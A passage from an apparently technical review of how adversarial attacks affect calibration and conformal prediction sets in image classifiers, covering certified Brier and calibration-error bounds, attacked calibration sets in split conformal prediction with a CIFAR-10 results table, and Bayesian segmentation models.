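On CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained network had a calibration error of 20.7% before any attack. The ordinary network's error was lower, at 18.8%, even after the worst attack.

Emde and colleagues then derive a worst-case bound. Besides certifying each label, randomised smoothing gives a lower limit $l_n$ and an upper limit $u_n$ on its confidence. The bound is on the Brier score, here the average squared difference between confidence and correctness, where correctness is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Because the labels cannot change, the attacker can do no better than push every right answer to its lower limit and every wrong answer to its upper limit:

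$$\text{worst Brier score} = \frac1N\Big[\sum_{\text{right}} (1-l_n)^2 + \sum_{\text{wrong}} u_n^2\Big].$$

For example, a classifier might give one right answer with 90% confidence and one wrong answer with 80%. If an attacker can push the first confidence as low as 75% and the second as high as 93%, the Brier score is 0.33 on the clean images and at most 0.46 under attack.

The expected calibration error is harder to bound because it groups answers into bins. Suppose a right answer and a wrong answer both have 50% confidence and share a bin. Half the answers in the bin are right, so the error is zero. If an attacker lowers the right answer's confidence to 45% and raises the wrong one's to 55%, they fall into separate bins and the error rises to 55%.

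Finding the worst case therefore means choosing a bin as well as a confidence for every answer. Emde and colleagues write this as a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem with both whole-number and continuous variables, and solve it approximately. Unlike the Brier bound, the result is only an estimate, because the search may stop below the true maximum.

They also use these attacks in training, and report that this can improve certified calibration. Unlike UCAT and LiST, this approach directly targets the worst-case calibration an attacker can cause, but it protects only images whose labels are already certified. A network trained with LiST could also supply the limits on confidence, but at $L = 35$ these limits would be wide.

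### Prediction sets under attack

Split conformal prediction expresses uncertainty by returning a set of labels instead of one label with a confidence. Coverage is the share of images whose set contains the true label. For a target of 90%, the procedure is:

1. For each of $n$ held-out calibration images, compute a score: 1 minus the probability that the network gives the true label.
2. Sort the scores and let $Q$ be the one at position $0.9(n+1)$, rounded up.
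3. For a new image, return every label with a probability of at least $1-Q$.

With 99 calibration images, $Q$ is the 90th smallest score. If $Q$ is 0.8, an image with class probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 gets the first two labels. If the calibration and test images are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, the sets reach at least 90% coverage on average, however bad the network is.

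An attack breaks that condition. If it lowers the true label's probability from 0.3 to 0.1, the label drops out of the prediction set in the example. *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (2025) shows coverage failing this way when a system calibrated on clean images is attacked with PGD.

Qian and Xing (2025), in *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks*, therefore attack the calibration images as well. This raises $Q$, so the prediction sets include more labels. If the test attack uses the same method and budget, the calibration and test images are exchangeable again and the coverage guarantee holds. They also show that coverage should stay within a chosen tolerance over a range of test budgets, and that a stronger calibration attack shifts this range upwards.

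The drawback is that the prediction sets are larger. The table gives results for a vision transformer on CIFAR-10, with calibration images attacked at 8/255 and a coverage target of 90%. The last column gives the average number of labels in a set, out of ten.

| Training budget | Coverage at 2/255 | Coverage at 8/255 | Coverage at 14/255 | Labels at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.0% | 89.3% | 85.2% | 7.97 |
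| 4/255 | 93.6% | 90.7% | 86.1% | 4.38 |
| 8/255 | 91.3% | 91.4% | 89.9% | 2.71 |
| 12/255 | 70.7% | 90.0% | 92.0% | 1.11 |
| 16/255 | 67.1% | 90.3% | 94.1% | 1.46 |

Without adversarial training, the sets are almost useless. One could get 90% coverage without looking at the image by returning nine labels at random, and this network needs eight. Adversarial training makes the sets much smaller at about the same coverage. (The theorem that Qian and Xing offer to explain this has an inequality the wrong way round, but reversing it gives the result they want.)

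The last two rows are too good to trust. Coverage rises with the test budget, even though an attacker with a budget of 14/255 can use any perturbation allowed at 2/255. If few of the sets in the fourth row were empty, the network's top prediction must also have been correct for roughly 80% or more of the images attacked at 8/255, well above the best result on RobustBench. Qian and Xing trained, calibrated and tested only with FGSM. The pattern looks like the catastrophic overfitting that one-step adversarial training can cause, so testing with PGD would probably give much lower coverage.

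The coverage figures come from attacked images, and the attack is relevant to the uncertainty because an attacker removes the true label from the set by lowering its probability. But Qian and Xing did not test attacks that aim to enlarge the sets until they are no longer helpful.

A stronger approach bounds how far any attack within the budget can move the scores and enlarges the sets accordingly. *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* does this using random noise, and its robust sets kept their coverage under an attack designed for smoothed models. *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* (2025) instead uses a Lipschitz limit, which also lets it certify how far the coverage of ordinary sets can fall, for all budgets at once.

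Coverage alone is a poor measure of how useful a system is. In the CIFAR-100 experiments in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness with Conformal Prediction* (2025), networks trained in different ways all reached about 90% coverage, but their average set sizes ranged from 8 to 74 of the 100 labels.

### Bayesian networks

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have reported both robust accuracy and calibration error for a Bayesian neural network under an adaptive attack. Zhou, Toussaint and colleagues (2026), in *Segment Anything with Robust Uncertainty-Accuracy Correlation*, come close to this in training but not in testing. They added a Bayesian output stage to SAM2, a model that outlines objects in images, and trained it against two networks that alter the colours and shapes of objects to cause errors and make the model's uncertainty misleading.

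With this training, the Bayesian model had a calibration error of 11.7% on 23 new kinds of image, compared with 12.3% without it. Training on PGD examples instead raised the error to 13.0%. But Zhou and colleagues tested the model on unfamiliar images rather than attacked ones, so the small improvement is not evidence of calibration under attack.

Arce and colleagues came closest to testing calibration under attack in their 2025 work on an attack-channel framework, where they measured accuracy and negative log-likelihood under PGD+. Negative log-likelihood penalises confident mistakes, but it also improves when a network makes fewer mistakes, so it can't show on its own whether the remaining confidence is justified.
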